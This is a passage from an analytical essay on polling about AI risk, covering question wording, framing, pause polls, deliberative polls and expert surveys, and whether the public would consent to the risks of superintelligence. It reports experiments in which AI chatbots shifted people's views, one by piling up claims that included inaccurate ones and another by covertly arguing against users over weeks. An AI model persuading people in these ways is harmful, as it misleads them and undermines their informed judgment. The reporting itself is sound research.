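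The two theories differ in how large a majority they allow. If seven people in ten choose between two answers at random, with even odds, no majority can exceed 65 percent, even if everyone with a real opinion is on the same side. The AI Policy Institute found 82 percent in favour of holding back AI smarter than humans until companies can show they can control it. Random answers at that rate could not have produced this result. Either more people have real views about AI than Converse found on older issues, or something in the question led undecided people to the same answer.

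Some evidence suggests that people answer from what a question brings to mind. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it and 46 percent about AI causing it. Extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction, so people with a fixed level of concern about extinction should not have become more worried when the pollster named a cause.

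People who express concern about AI when asked may not worry about it the rest of the time. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found in the same month that 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It also warned that people may give "pseudo-opinions" when asked such unfamiliar questions.

### Invented laws and "don't know"

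The most direct test for non-attitudes is to ask about something that doesn't exist. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported asking people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion on it, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

No pollster seems to have published a similar test with an invented AI law, but we can calculate how much non-attitudes could change the results. As an extreme assumption, suppose a third of all respondents made up their answers and all of these answers were on the cautious side, the worst case for critics of AI. Removing them would reduce the AI Policy Institute's 82 percent who want proof of control to 49, still far more than the 8 percent who disagreed. It would reduce AP-NORC's 64 percent who say AI is developing too fast to 31, slightly fewer than the 35 percent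 who gave other answers.

Another way to filter out non-attitudes is to offer "don't know" or "not sure" as an answer. In experiments from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that this typically drew about a fifth of respondents away from other answers, but usually left the balance between the two sides much the same. YouGov's two polls on the pace of AI in May 2026 fit this pattern. Among people who gave an opinion, about the same share chose "too fast" in both polls, although only one poll recorded any unsure respondents. The polls weren't an experiment, though, and AI pollsters don't seem to have run one. Pew Research Center could easily do so, since it already assigns panellists at random to one of two forms in the questionnaire for *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

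The number of people who say they are unsure depends heavily on the question. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 1 percent of the 1,330 respondents were not sure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33 percent of the same respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. In YouGov's April survey, *AI poll results* (2026), 11 percent were not sure whether they wanted more or less regulation, and only 4 percent wanted less. People seem much surer that they want more regulation than about who should be in charge of it. We should expect more non-attitudes when people are asked whether they would accept a given chance of catastrophe in return for a given benefit, because that question is harder than either of these.

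### Agreeing with both sides

Some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Hill and Roberts 2023) describes experiments in which random groups of respondents received opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions. The tendency to say yes inflated the estimated prevalence of some conspiratorial beliefs by more than 50 percent. It was strongest among younger people, the least educated, and those at either political extreme.

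The Sentience Institute tested opposite statements about AI regulation in a 2023 survey. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, while 37 percent agreed with a statement opposing such regulation. These percentages leave out people with no opinion (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*), so they should add up to 100 if wording made no difference, but they add up to 108. If the habit of agreeing with statements inflated both figures equally, it added 4 points to each, and the real division was 67 to 33. With 1,099 respondents, chance could account for part of the excess.

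A correction of this size would make little difference to the AI Policy Institute's 82 percent, which also came from an agree-or-disagree question. But its question was more complicated than the Sentience Institute's, so it might need a larger correction. The AI Policy Institute could find out by asking half of its next sample whether companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can show that they can control it.

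People also agree with opposing policies when each one sounds reasonable. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 GovAI survey report, found that respondents on average weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened an arms race. They also weakly agreed that it should cooperate with China even if it had to give up some advantages. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other. A pollster who had asked about only one of these policies could have reported public support for it.

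### The same facts in different words

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how someone presents a question or issue. In some experiments the two versions are logically equivalent. In the best known, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options were worded in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option, now described as 400 people dying.

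Switching between equivalent wordings often has a smaller effect. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18 percent when the outcomes were given as survival rates and by 44 percent when the same outcomes were given as death rates. That is a large shift in a decision about a risk to life, but most people chose surgery both times.

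Measured support for a ban can also depend on whether a poll asks about forbidding something or allowing it. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62 percent of Americans thought the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent thought it should forbid them. If the same is true of superintelligence, a poll asking whether the government should forbid it will find less opposition than one asking whether the government should allow it.

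Nobody seems to have published such a test for the gamble that the consent claim describes, though it would be simple to run. Half of the respondents would read that there is a 95 percent chance that humanity survives, and the other half that there is a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. If many more people accepted the gamble in the first version, neither group's answers would be good evidence of what people really want. Someone who argues that people would consent if they were fully rational could correctly say that respondents had made an error, but it would be just as fair to blame that error for the acceptances as for the refusals. The researchers would have to show people both versions and ask them to decide again.

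Most AI experiments use a different kind of framing, in which one version adds a consideration or stresses it more. Responding to this isn't irrational, since a person who becomes more favourable after reading about cures may not have thought of them before.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, technology leaders signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov asked 20,810 adults about the proposal in early April, and 69 percent supported a pause. The question mentioned the letter's more than 1,000 signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but it gave no reason to oppose a pause.

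Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov then ran a split-ballot experiment, randomly assigning each of 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings of a question. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 people a similar question later that month. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed, gave the view of other leaders who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. AI Impacts, a research group, lists another question from 2023, which the AI Policy Institute asked through YouGov.

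| Survey in 2023 | What the question contained | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The letter and its fears | 69 | 13 |
| YouGov, second poll | No arguments | 57 | 22 |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter and its fears | 61 | 19 |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities | Leaders on both sides, and a neutral option | 51 | 25 |
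| AI Policy Institute | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49 | 25 |

YouGov concluded that question wording had little effect among the versions it tried. But each group had only about 330 people, so the difference between two groups would have to be more than about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment therefore rules out a reversal but could have missed a modest effect.

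Support was 69 percent in the first poll and 61 percent among people who read the identical question in the second. That gap is larger than the gap between any two wordings in the experiment, and is probably too large to be chance. Earlier questions don't readily explain it, because the second poll had just asked about AI ending humanity, which should have made people more cautious about AI. The letter may have been fresher in people's minds during the first poll, or the samples may have differed.

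Rethink Priorities' lower figure also has several possible causes. A fifth of its respondents chose the neutral answer. Among those who took a side, 67 percent supported a pause, compared with 75 percent in YouGov's balanced version. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,510 Prolific users with a more representative sample of 1,099 Americans. Among the Prolific users, 57 percent supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the more representative sample. Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers accounted for demographic differences. Part of the apparent effect of wording may therefore come from differences in who answered.

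In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least about two to one. None measured whether people would accept a catastrophic risk, and a six-month pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence. But the results are evidence against the idea that a few loaded words created the majority.

### Longer texts

A one-sentence argument in a question may be too little to change people's opinions. In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), 58 percent of people supported developing AI when they read no argument, 59 percent after one sentence about its promise, and 55 percent after one sentence about dangers that included the end of humanity.

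Full articles have more effect. In May 2024, researchers had about 1,700 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while another 1,330 read only a brief definition. The articles covered everyday matters such as jobs, health care, education and public safety. On a scale from 1 to 7, the favourable article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.67. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one had no detectable effect on it. The researchers removed people who spent under 30 seconds on their article, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than the comparison group.

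Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also found that beliefs moved much more than support for regulation. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text on how AI helps or harms the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. Participants then gave answers on scales from −100 to 100:

| Average answer | After favourable text | No text | After unfavourable text |
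|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment will be positive | 29 | 9 | −21 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 37 | 42 | 47 |

The unfavourable text turned the average belief from mildly positive to clearly negative, but the average participant favoured regulation whichever text they read. The drop in support for regulation after the favourable text was small enough to be due to chance. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling changed more, rising by about 15 points after the favourable text, which was about energy savings in buildings and so gave people a direct reason to want the subsidy.

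Describing AI in human terms may have little effect on public attitudes, although critics of the AI industry often complain that it misleads people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people, most of whom read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version mentioned how AI models "think", while another referred to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers measured 13 attitudes, including views on who is responsible for AI's harms and whether humans might lose control. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 attitudes and was inconclusive on the other.

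A further 97 of the 815 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a likelihood ratio of about 147,000 to 1. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether these readers became more worried about losing control of AI, the attitude closest to the consent debate. Hou and colleagues compared the readers only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the study was about.

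Zhang and Dafoe's arms-race experiment also had mixed results. Respondents read an article about the need to stay ahead of China, one warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, or one giving a similar warning but appealing to common humanity. Only the plain warning clearly changed preferences. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger programme of tests, with 7,867 participants in three online experiments. It appeared in May 2026, but the experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so many participants had little or no experience of chatbots. The experiments concerned bias in AI systems, not catastrophe. The most useful result for this debate comes from a pilot survey of 250 people, who each read one of five short definitions of AI as a way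 of finding patterns in data. After reading it, 21 percent said that their understanding of AI had changed. Opening a poll with a definition may therefore influence the answers.

### When the majority reverses

None of these randomized tests turned a majority in favour of restricting AI into a majority against it. Some separate polls do show opposite majorities, but those polls usually differ in more than wording.

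Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41 percent expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48 percent expecting more good and 31 percent more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have suggested hostile robots. Rethink Priorities offered more finely graded answers, which left fewer people in the middle, and its respondents, recruited through Prolific, were probably less worried about AI than other Americans. Nobody can tell from these two polls how much each difference contributed to the gap.

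Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* suggests another reason for such reversals. It reports that most people think of AI as part of their daily lives and view it positively on balance, while those who think about its effects on society view it negatively on balance. These people chose their own perspective, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing someone's perspective would change their mind. But a question about "AI" evidently lets respondents decide which aspect of it to evaluate.

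Surveys may also give opposite results because their questions are about different things. Public First found that more people thought a ban on new AI research was a bad idea than a good one, whereas 63 percent in the Sentience Institute's survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Someone can consistently oppose the first ban and support the second. Only support for a ban on AI smarter than humans is directly relevant to the consent claim.

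### How many people change sides

To see how stable opinion is, researchers have to ask the same people the same question at least twice and compare each person's answers, because the total can stay steady even when many people change their minds. In Annenberg's spring and summer surveys of mostly the same people, the share who thought there was too little regulation rose from 65 to 68 percent. If the two groups were identical, as few as 3 percent of people could have changed their answer, or as many as 67 percent if 32 percent stopped saying "too little" and 35 percent started. Annenberg could settle how many did by publishing how each person's two answers compare.

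Other panels could show how many people changed sides on AI between interviews, but none of those described here seems to have published that count. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, announced that they would report how Americans who had answered a question about managing AI in 2018 answered it five years later. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* followed 1,226 people in Finland from 2021 to 2024 and covers 12 uses of AI, from medicine to political decisions. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries over three waves. It found that people with consistently higher political trust, especially in the EU, were more positive about AI, which suggests that attitudes to AI have some durable basis.

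Without such a count, research on other subjects gives only a rough idea of what to expect. Schimpf followed populist attitudes in Germany through six interviews between 2017 and 2021 and found them stable in only one person in three. Views about a new technology might be less stable, or more stable if they depend on something lasting like trust. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) examines another problem with panels, which is that repeated interviews may make people reflect on a subject and so change the attitudes researchers are trying to track.

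### Unstable opposition is not consent

A defender of AI development can use these findings to weaken the case against the consent claim. If a person opposes superintelligence in one interview and might support it in the next, the first answer is hard to call a refusal, and it is less likely to express a deep commitment like that of Enoch's Christian Scientist.

But doubts about the poll don't let the defender conclude that people would consent, because they can at most cancel the evidence against consent. The earlier example, with invented numbers, started at 50 percent confidence that people would consent when asked. A majority for holding back superintelligence until it is safe had a probability of 0.25 if they would consent and 0.9 if they would not, so finding one lowered confidence to about 22 percent. Now suppose there is an even chance that the wording alone decided the result, and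 that if it did, the probability of a cautious majority was 0.8 whatever people would consent to. The two probabilities become 0.525 and 0.85, and confidence rises from 22 to 38 percent. If the wording certainly decided the result, confidence would return to 50 percent.

The same doubts apply to favourable polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works with Democrats. ITIF reasonably objects that the survey offered false choices between helping workers and enriching companies, and used emotionally loaded language before measuring people's views. It nevertheless accepts the survey's finding that 44 percent of Americans are optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic, which it says "reflects actual public sentiment". If the survey's wording made people more negative,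 optimism might be higher than 44 percent, but ITIF would need a better survey to show that. The consent claim is about superintelligence, yet ITIF dismisses the finding that 69 percent expect superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful as a reaction to science fiction.

Polls that find growing optimism need the same care. James and Elbaum report in *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?* that voters were more hopeful about AI in August 2025 than in July 2023. The polling firm Echelon Insights asked identical questions both times, so wording did not cause the change. But the level of hope in either year could still depend on the wording, and voters had also become more open to regulating AI. The answer scale can also make opinions of AI look more favourable. Kantar's *How to improve survey data reliability by labelling scales* describes a test in which half the respondents rated their experience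 and comfort with AI from 1 to 5 with only the end points labelled. Their answers bunched at 4, which did not happen when every point had a label.

Unstable answers also raise a problem for the consent claim itself, because saying that people would agree if asked assumes that there is an answer they would give. If someone would accept a risk described as a 95 percent chance of survival but refuse the same risk described as a 5 percent chance of death, there may be no fact about whether they would agree. If a company chose the wording that got a yes, that answer would not show whether people were willing.

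### Who has to show what

If a patient agrees to an operation on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, the surgeon does not have permission to operate while the patient is undecided. In Enoch's terms, the decision remains the patient's even while they are unable to make it. If the people at risk from AI likewise have the last say over that risk, AI companies do not have permission while opinion is unsettled, and anyone who claims that those people would consent has to provide the evidence.

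Critics also need evidence if they claim that most Americans refuse the risk. They must show that a majority holds this view under different question wordings, including ones that state the benefits and the odds. Polls about proof of safety come closer to showing this than polls about the pace of development, but no poll has fully shown it. Critics who claim only that the companies have no permission don't need polling evidence.

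The defender's best reply is that delay also affects people without their consent. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites continue while the public makes up its mind, and unsettled opinion is no better evidence that people accept those deaths than that they accept a gamble. Those deaths matter, but ordinary morality treats withholding help differently from endangering people. A company usually needs people's permission to endanger them, but not to hold back a dangerous technology that might have helped them. A government that bans the technology needs a further justification, because it also stops people who would willingly take the risk. One possible justification is that nobody can take this risk without imposing it on others.

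Waiting also lets people who are undecided this year agree or refuse next year, if they are still alive, whereas nobody could reconsider after a catastrophe that killed everyone. This is a reason to wait while opinion has a realistic chance of settling, but it weakens if people stay undecided for decades while others die of diseases that AI might have cured.

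## What people think after information, argument or deliberation

People who are undecided about AI might make up their minds once they know more. Anyone who claims that the public would consent if informed is predicting what they would decide, and also that opposition would shrink substantially as people learned the relevant facts. If 64 percent of a population object to a risk, more than 14 people in every 100 would have to drop their objections before the objectors became a minority.

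A direct test would start with a random sample of the public. Researchers would brief a random half of the sample on the dangers and benefits of superintelligence, check that this half had learned something, and then ask everyone whether they would accept a stated chance of catastrophe in exchange for a stated benefit. Nobody seems to have run this study. The existing evidence comes from people who read a warning, argued with a chatbot, deliberated in groups or already knew more than others.

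### Which facts people lack

The prediction assumes that ignorance mostly makes people too worried. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31 percent disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons. The most common, at 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more. Other reasons were that AI would not cause extinction (23 percent) and that it was not a threat yet (22 percent).

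About 9 percent of those who disagreed said that AI would stay under human control, often because they thought a program can only do what someone programs it to do. A further 5 percent thought AI could not cause harm because it was not intelligent, conscious or independent enough. Rethink Priorities suspects that many of these comments rest on factual confusion. Today's AI systems learn most of their behaviour from data, and developers cannot fully predict it, so people who learned this would have one less reason to be calm. Only 9 percent mentioned AI's benefits.

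Learning what specialists think could also make some people worry more about AI and others worry less. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, mention an earlier survey in which the median American put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15 percent, although the most common answer was around 1 percent. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5 percent, in answer to a slightly different question. If everyone adopted the researchers' figure, someone who had said 15 percent would worry less and someone who had said 1 percent would worry more. Both would then put the risk above the 2 percent that Aaronson would accept.

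### Hearing a warning

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of AI's dangers, tested seven news articles and videos on Americans. They included an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an essay in Time that called for shutting AI development down. A different group of 50 people saw each item, and answered the same questions before and after it. The average answers to two questions about a six-month pause in training more powerful systems were as follows:

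| Question | Answer | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI labs pause? | Yes | 24 | 39 |
| | Maybe | 37 | 34 |
| | No | 39 | 27 |
| Should the government impose a pause if they don't? | Yes | 22 | 35 |
| | Maybe | 34 | 34 |
| | No | 44 | 31 |

Even after the warnings, far fewer people said yes than in YouGov's polls that month, where between 57 and 69 percent supported a pause. The "maybe" option probably attracted people who would have supported a pause if forced to choose, and the respondents came from Prolific, whose users seem less worried about AI than other Americans. The study is therefore better evidence of how warnings change opinion than of how many Americans support a pause.

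Opinion moved toward caution, which is the opposite of what the consent claim predicts. But the items mostly presented the dangers of AI, so participants heard mostly one side's case and were not informed in the sense the claim requires. The Existential Risk Observatory also compared people's answers only with their own earlier ones, and some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The 2024 experiment with mock news articles had a comparison group, and its unfavourable article moved support for AI nearly three times as far as its favourable one. This gives critics some reason to think that bad news about AI affects opinion more than good news.

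A similar test took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk and then discussed counterarguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, although 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer.

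Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The newcomers may have had the most to learn, or they may have been easier to persuade because they did not know the replies to what Soares said. The estimates given before the talk favour the second explanation, because people who had heard a great deal about the danger gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. If learning these arguments permanently raised people's estimates, the more familiar group should have started higher. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, so neither group resembles people outside with the same familiarity with the subject.

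Outside such studies, the public has been exposed to the warnings for years. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century. About 7 percent named AI in December 2022, 12 percent did in April 2023, and 34 percent did according to a later update. Yet Gallup found that almost the same share of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2026 as in 2023. The surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that many people can become aware of the danger without turning against the technology.

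### Changing someone's mind is not the same as informing them

A defender of AI development could run a similar study with arguments in favour of the gamble, and might well report a large shift toward consent. AI systems are now good at producing shifts in opinion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, then had an AI system or a human argue for it in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the human persuaders, who included world champion debaters.

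If an AI company reported that nearly half of all opponents accept the risk of superintelligence after a 15-minute discussion, findings by Hackenburg and colleagues would give reasons to doubt that the opponents' consent was informed. In their study, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. The total number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. How often a persuader said false things had almost no relation to whether the listener suspected lying, and people felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Researchers who want to know whether someone is informed therefore need to test what the person knows and cannot rely on the person's impression of having learned a lot.

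The shift that the AI produced had also shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Someone who agreed to a catastrophic risk at first but went back to opposing it months later could fairly complain if a company had acted on their first answer.

People can change their minds because they have heard a good argument, but it is hard to tell when this has happened. An experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, shows why. Their chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. After one openly persuasive conversation, the estimated vote on a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 21 percentage points toward the side the chatbot had taken. Supporters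 and opponents both moved toward the opposing view, and both may have become better informed, since they heard arguments they had perhaps ignored. But the direction of each group's movement depended on the chatbot's instructions, so it could not show which policy an informed public would choose.

A shift of 21 points would turn a 60 percent majority against a risk into a 39 percent minority. The shift would count as evidence of informed consent only if it lasted after people also talked with someone arguing the other side. Researchers could test this by giving everyone both conversations in random order. If people ended up agreeing with whoever spoke last, the experiment would have measured persuasion. If most people accepted the risk in either order, that would be serious evidence for the hypothetical consent claim.

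Everyday use of chatbots seems to change people's views much less. For eight weeks, other participants in the same experiment used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of a basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The subject never came up for four in ten of them, and the estimated vote moved by 1 point, which could be chance. AI companies are therefore unlikely to create much consent or opposition just by having people use their products.

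### Giving people both sides

In its survey on AI, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2024) gave all respondents the same briefing on the policy options and asked them to judge strong arguments for and against each before making a recommendation. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text to check that it was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available, and the programme revised it in response. The programme also checked that someone with a high school education could follow the text.

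Support for regulation was high afterwards. According to The Fulcrum, 74 percent wanted a new federal agency to enforce rules on AI, including 68 percent of Republicans, and 72 percent wanted to require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. A majority also supported an international agency for the largest AI systems, modelled on the one that monitors nuclear energy. In a later survey, the University of Maryland found 80 percent support for two rules on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of things that never happened), down only 3 or 4 points since 2024.

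The survey collected people's recommendations only after the briefing, so it measures their informed opinions but not how much the briefing changed them. This matters little here, because the consent claim is about what informed people would think. The 74 percent is good evidence against the view that people want AI regulation only because they have never heard the case against it. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because someone might want a federal agency precisely so that the country can go on building powerful AI with less danger.

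Besides making a recommendation, participants in the programme rated how acceptable each proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". This scale could help test consent because people often consent to things they would not have chosen, as when a patient tolerates the side effects of a drug. A poll on policy preferences alone will miss anyone who dislikes the race to superintelligence but could tolerate it. Asking people, after a similar briefing, how tolerable they find a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would come close to testing whether they would consent if informed.

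### Deliberation about AI

People who read a briefing alone have little chance to ask questions or find flaws in their own reasoning. A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, adds discussion. The organizers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small moderated groups. The groups usually also question experts with opposing views. Participants then answer the survey again. The best versions also survey a control group that does not deliberate, because the news may change people's views in the meantime.

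This method comes closer than any other existing one to the conditions the consent claim names. It also goes a little way toward testing what people would consent to if fully rational, because participants can point out each other's mistakes. However, Sunstein has argued that groups of like-minded people tend to move to more extreme positions when they talk. Mixed groups and trained moderators reduce this danger, but they don't guarantee that participants will accept the best argument.

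The clearest result on AI supports the defender's position. In a deliberative poll described by Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy and development, participants considered whether public authorities should use AI to decide where to settle refugees, to help people move from welfare into work, and to inform parole decisions. After learning more about these uses, participants generally became more supportive of them. The study had a control group, so outside events are unlikely to explain the change.

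This is evidence that unfamiliarity makes people wary of AI and that knowledge can reassure them. But a bad parole decision harms a limited number of people, and officials can review and withdraw the system. The participants learned that particular uses with limited consequences were more reasonable than they had thought. Someone who studied superintelligence just as carefully would learn that its developers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

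Later deliberations have been larger or closer to national policy, but they have dealt with narrower matters than catastrophe. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 about Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. If researchers compared only the final answers of the national participants and their control group, a difference of less than about 9 points could be due to chance. For the smaller Colorado groups, that threshold is nearly 20 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation is more precise, but deliberation is expensive and its samples are still small.

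In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI) reports that the forum involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants could say they would rather nobody built these agents, but an agenda about how to develop and deploy them gives little weight to that view, so a company could not cite such a forum as permission to proceed.

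A Miami Herald article describes California's plan to let any resident answer a survey about AI in May 2026 and then have a random, representative group hold video discussions in June. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support. Residents wanted AI companies to answer for the damage their products do, limits on the burden that AI's use of resources places on communities and nature, and rules about which uses of AI are safe. These priorities resemble what ordinary polls find. But a list of priorities can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and an open survey includes only people who already care enough to answer it.

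### Deliberation about other risky technologies

None of these forums focused on the gamble on superintelligence, so the nearest precedents come from other technologies. In 2017, the South Korean government asked 471 citizens to deliberate on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. In the survey that began the process, 37 percent wanted to finish them, 28 percent wanted to stop and 36 percent were undecided. At the end, 60 percent voted to finish them and 40 percent to stop, and the government followed their recommendation.

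Support for a feared technology rose by 23 points, as a defender of AI would need, but opposition also rose, by 12 or 13 points. Among people who had taken a side in the first survey, 57 percent already wanted to finish the reactors, so deliberation mainly led undecided people to take sides, in about the same proportions as everyone else. If AI worked the same way, the present majority for caution would remain. The Korean citizens accepted two particular reactors but also voted, by a small majority, to reduce the country's future reliance on nuclear power.

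In Britain, by contrast, people became more concerned about the risks of genetically modified crops after studying them. During a government-sponsored debate in 2003, small groups spent two weeks looking into the subject between two meetings. They became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical ones, but more doubtful about others. People don't always warm to a risky technology as they study it, so a defender can't assume they would do so with AI.

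### Experts and the public

AI experts already have knowledge that other people would need a briefing to get, and they are more hopeful about AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarizes a Pew Research Center comparison, published in 2025, of more than 5,000 American adults with more than 1,000 AI researchers. The experts were much more optimistic about what AI would do for medicine, education and the economy. Fifty-six percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17 percent of the public.

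Despite their optimism, more than half of the experts, and about the same share of the public, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. If expert opinion is a guide to what an informed public would think, that public would expect more good from AI than people do now and would still want it regulated.

Experts also disagree about the risk of catastrophe, and their disagreement is partly related to what they know. Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth held both views. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often wastes time.

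Many of these experts knew little about AI safety research. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A defender who says that informed people are relaxed about AI therefore has to explain which information counts, because someone can know a great deal about how to build an AI system and not much about how one might escape control.

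Critics should also be careful with this finding, because people already worried about AI have a reason to study its dangers, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. Field tried to separate the two by randomly assigning each expert one of four texts to read, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story. None had a clear effect, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, which is far too few to detect a modest change. About one in ten invitees took part, and participants included members of an AI safety fellowship.

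The larger problem with treating experts as an informed public is that they differ from everyone else in their values and interests as well as their knowledge. People who choose careers in AI probably liked the technology to begin with and may earn high salaries from it. Loakman and Lin asked 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, recruited mostly through email lists and social media, whether companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Among practitioners, 31 percent were in favour, compared with 4 percent of the public. Practitioners know more about how training works, but they also benefit from free data, a conflict of interest that Loakman and Lin point out. Even so, 64 percent of the practitioners were opposed.

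General education is a poor substitute for expertise. Elsey and Moss surveyed 1,452 adults in Britain, and about 9 percent named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. Better-educated people were not clearly more or less likely to name it.

### Estimating what an informed public would think

Modelled informed opinion is a statistical estimate of what a population would think if everyone were as well informed as its best-informed members. Political scientists can produce it without briefing anyone. Larry Bartels used the method in 1996 to study American presidential elections, and Scott Althaus applied it to opinions about policy in 1998.

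The method needs a survey that asks for people's opinions, tests their knowledge and records characteristics such as age, sex, income, education and party. In a simple version, a researcher fits an equation of this form:

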